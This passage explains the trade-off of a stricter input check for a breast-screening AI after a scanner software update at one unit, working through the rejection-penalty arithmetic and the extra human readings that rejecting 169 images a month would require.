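A stricter input check would prevent some silent failures but reject more images. Suppose the service rejects every image with Unit C's new software version. At the old rate, the model would have recalled about 20 of the 169 women instead of 51, so roughly 31 answers are suspect. The check removes those 31, along with about 138 that were probably usable. With Condessa and colleagues' penalties of 1 for a wrong answer and ρ for a rejection, the check lowers the total penalty only when ρ is below 31/169, or about 0.18.

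Where two people already read every screening exam, a rejection does little harm, because the woman receives the same care as without the AI. If the AI has replaced the second reader, someone has to do 169 more readings a month for this unit alone. Those readings also add to the labelled cases needed to set a new threshold, after which the service can begin to accept the new software version.
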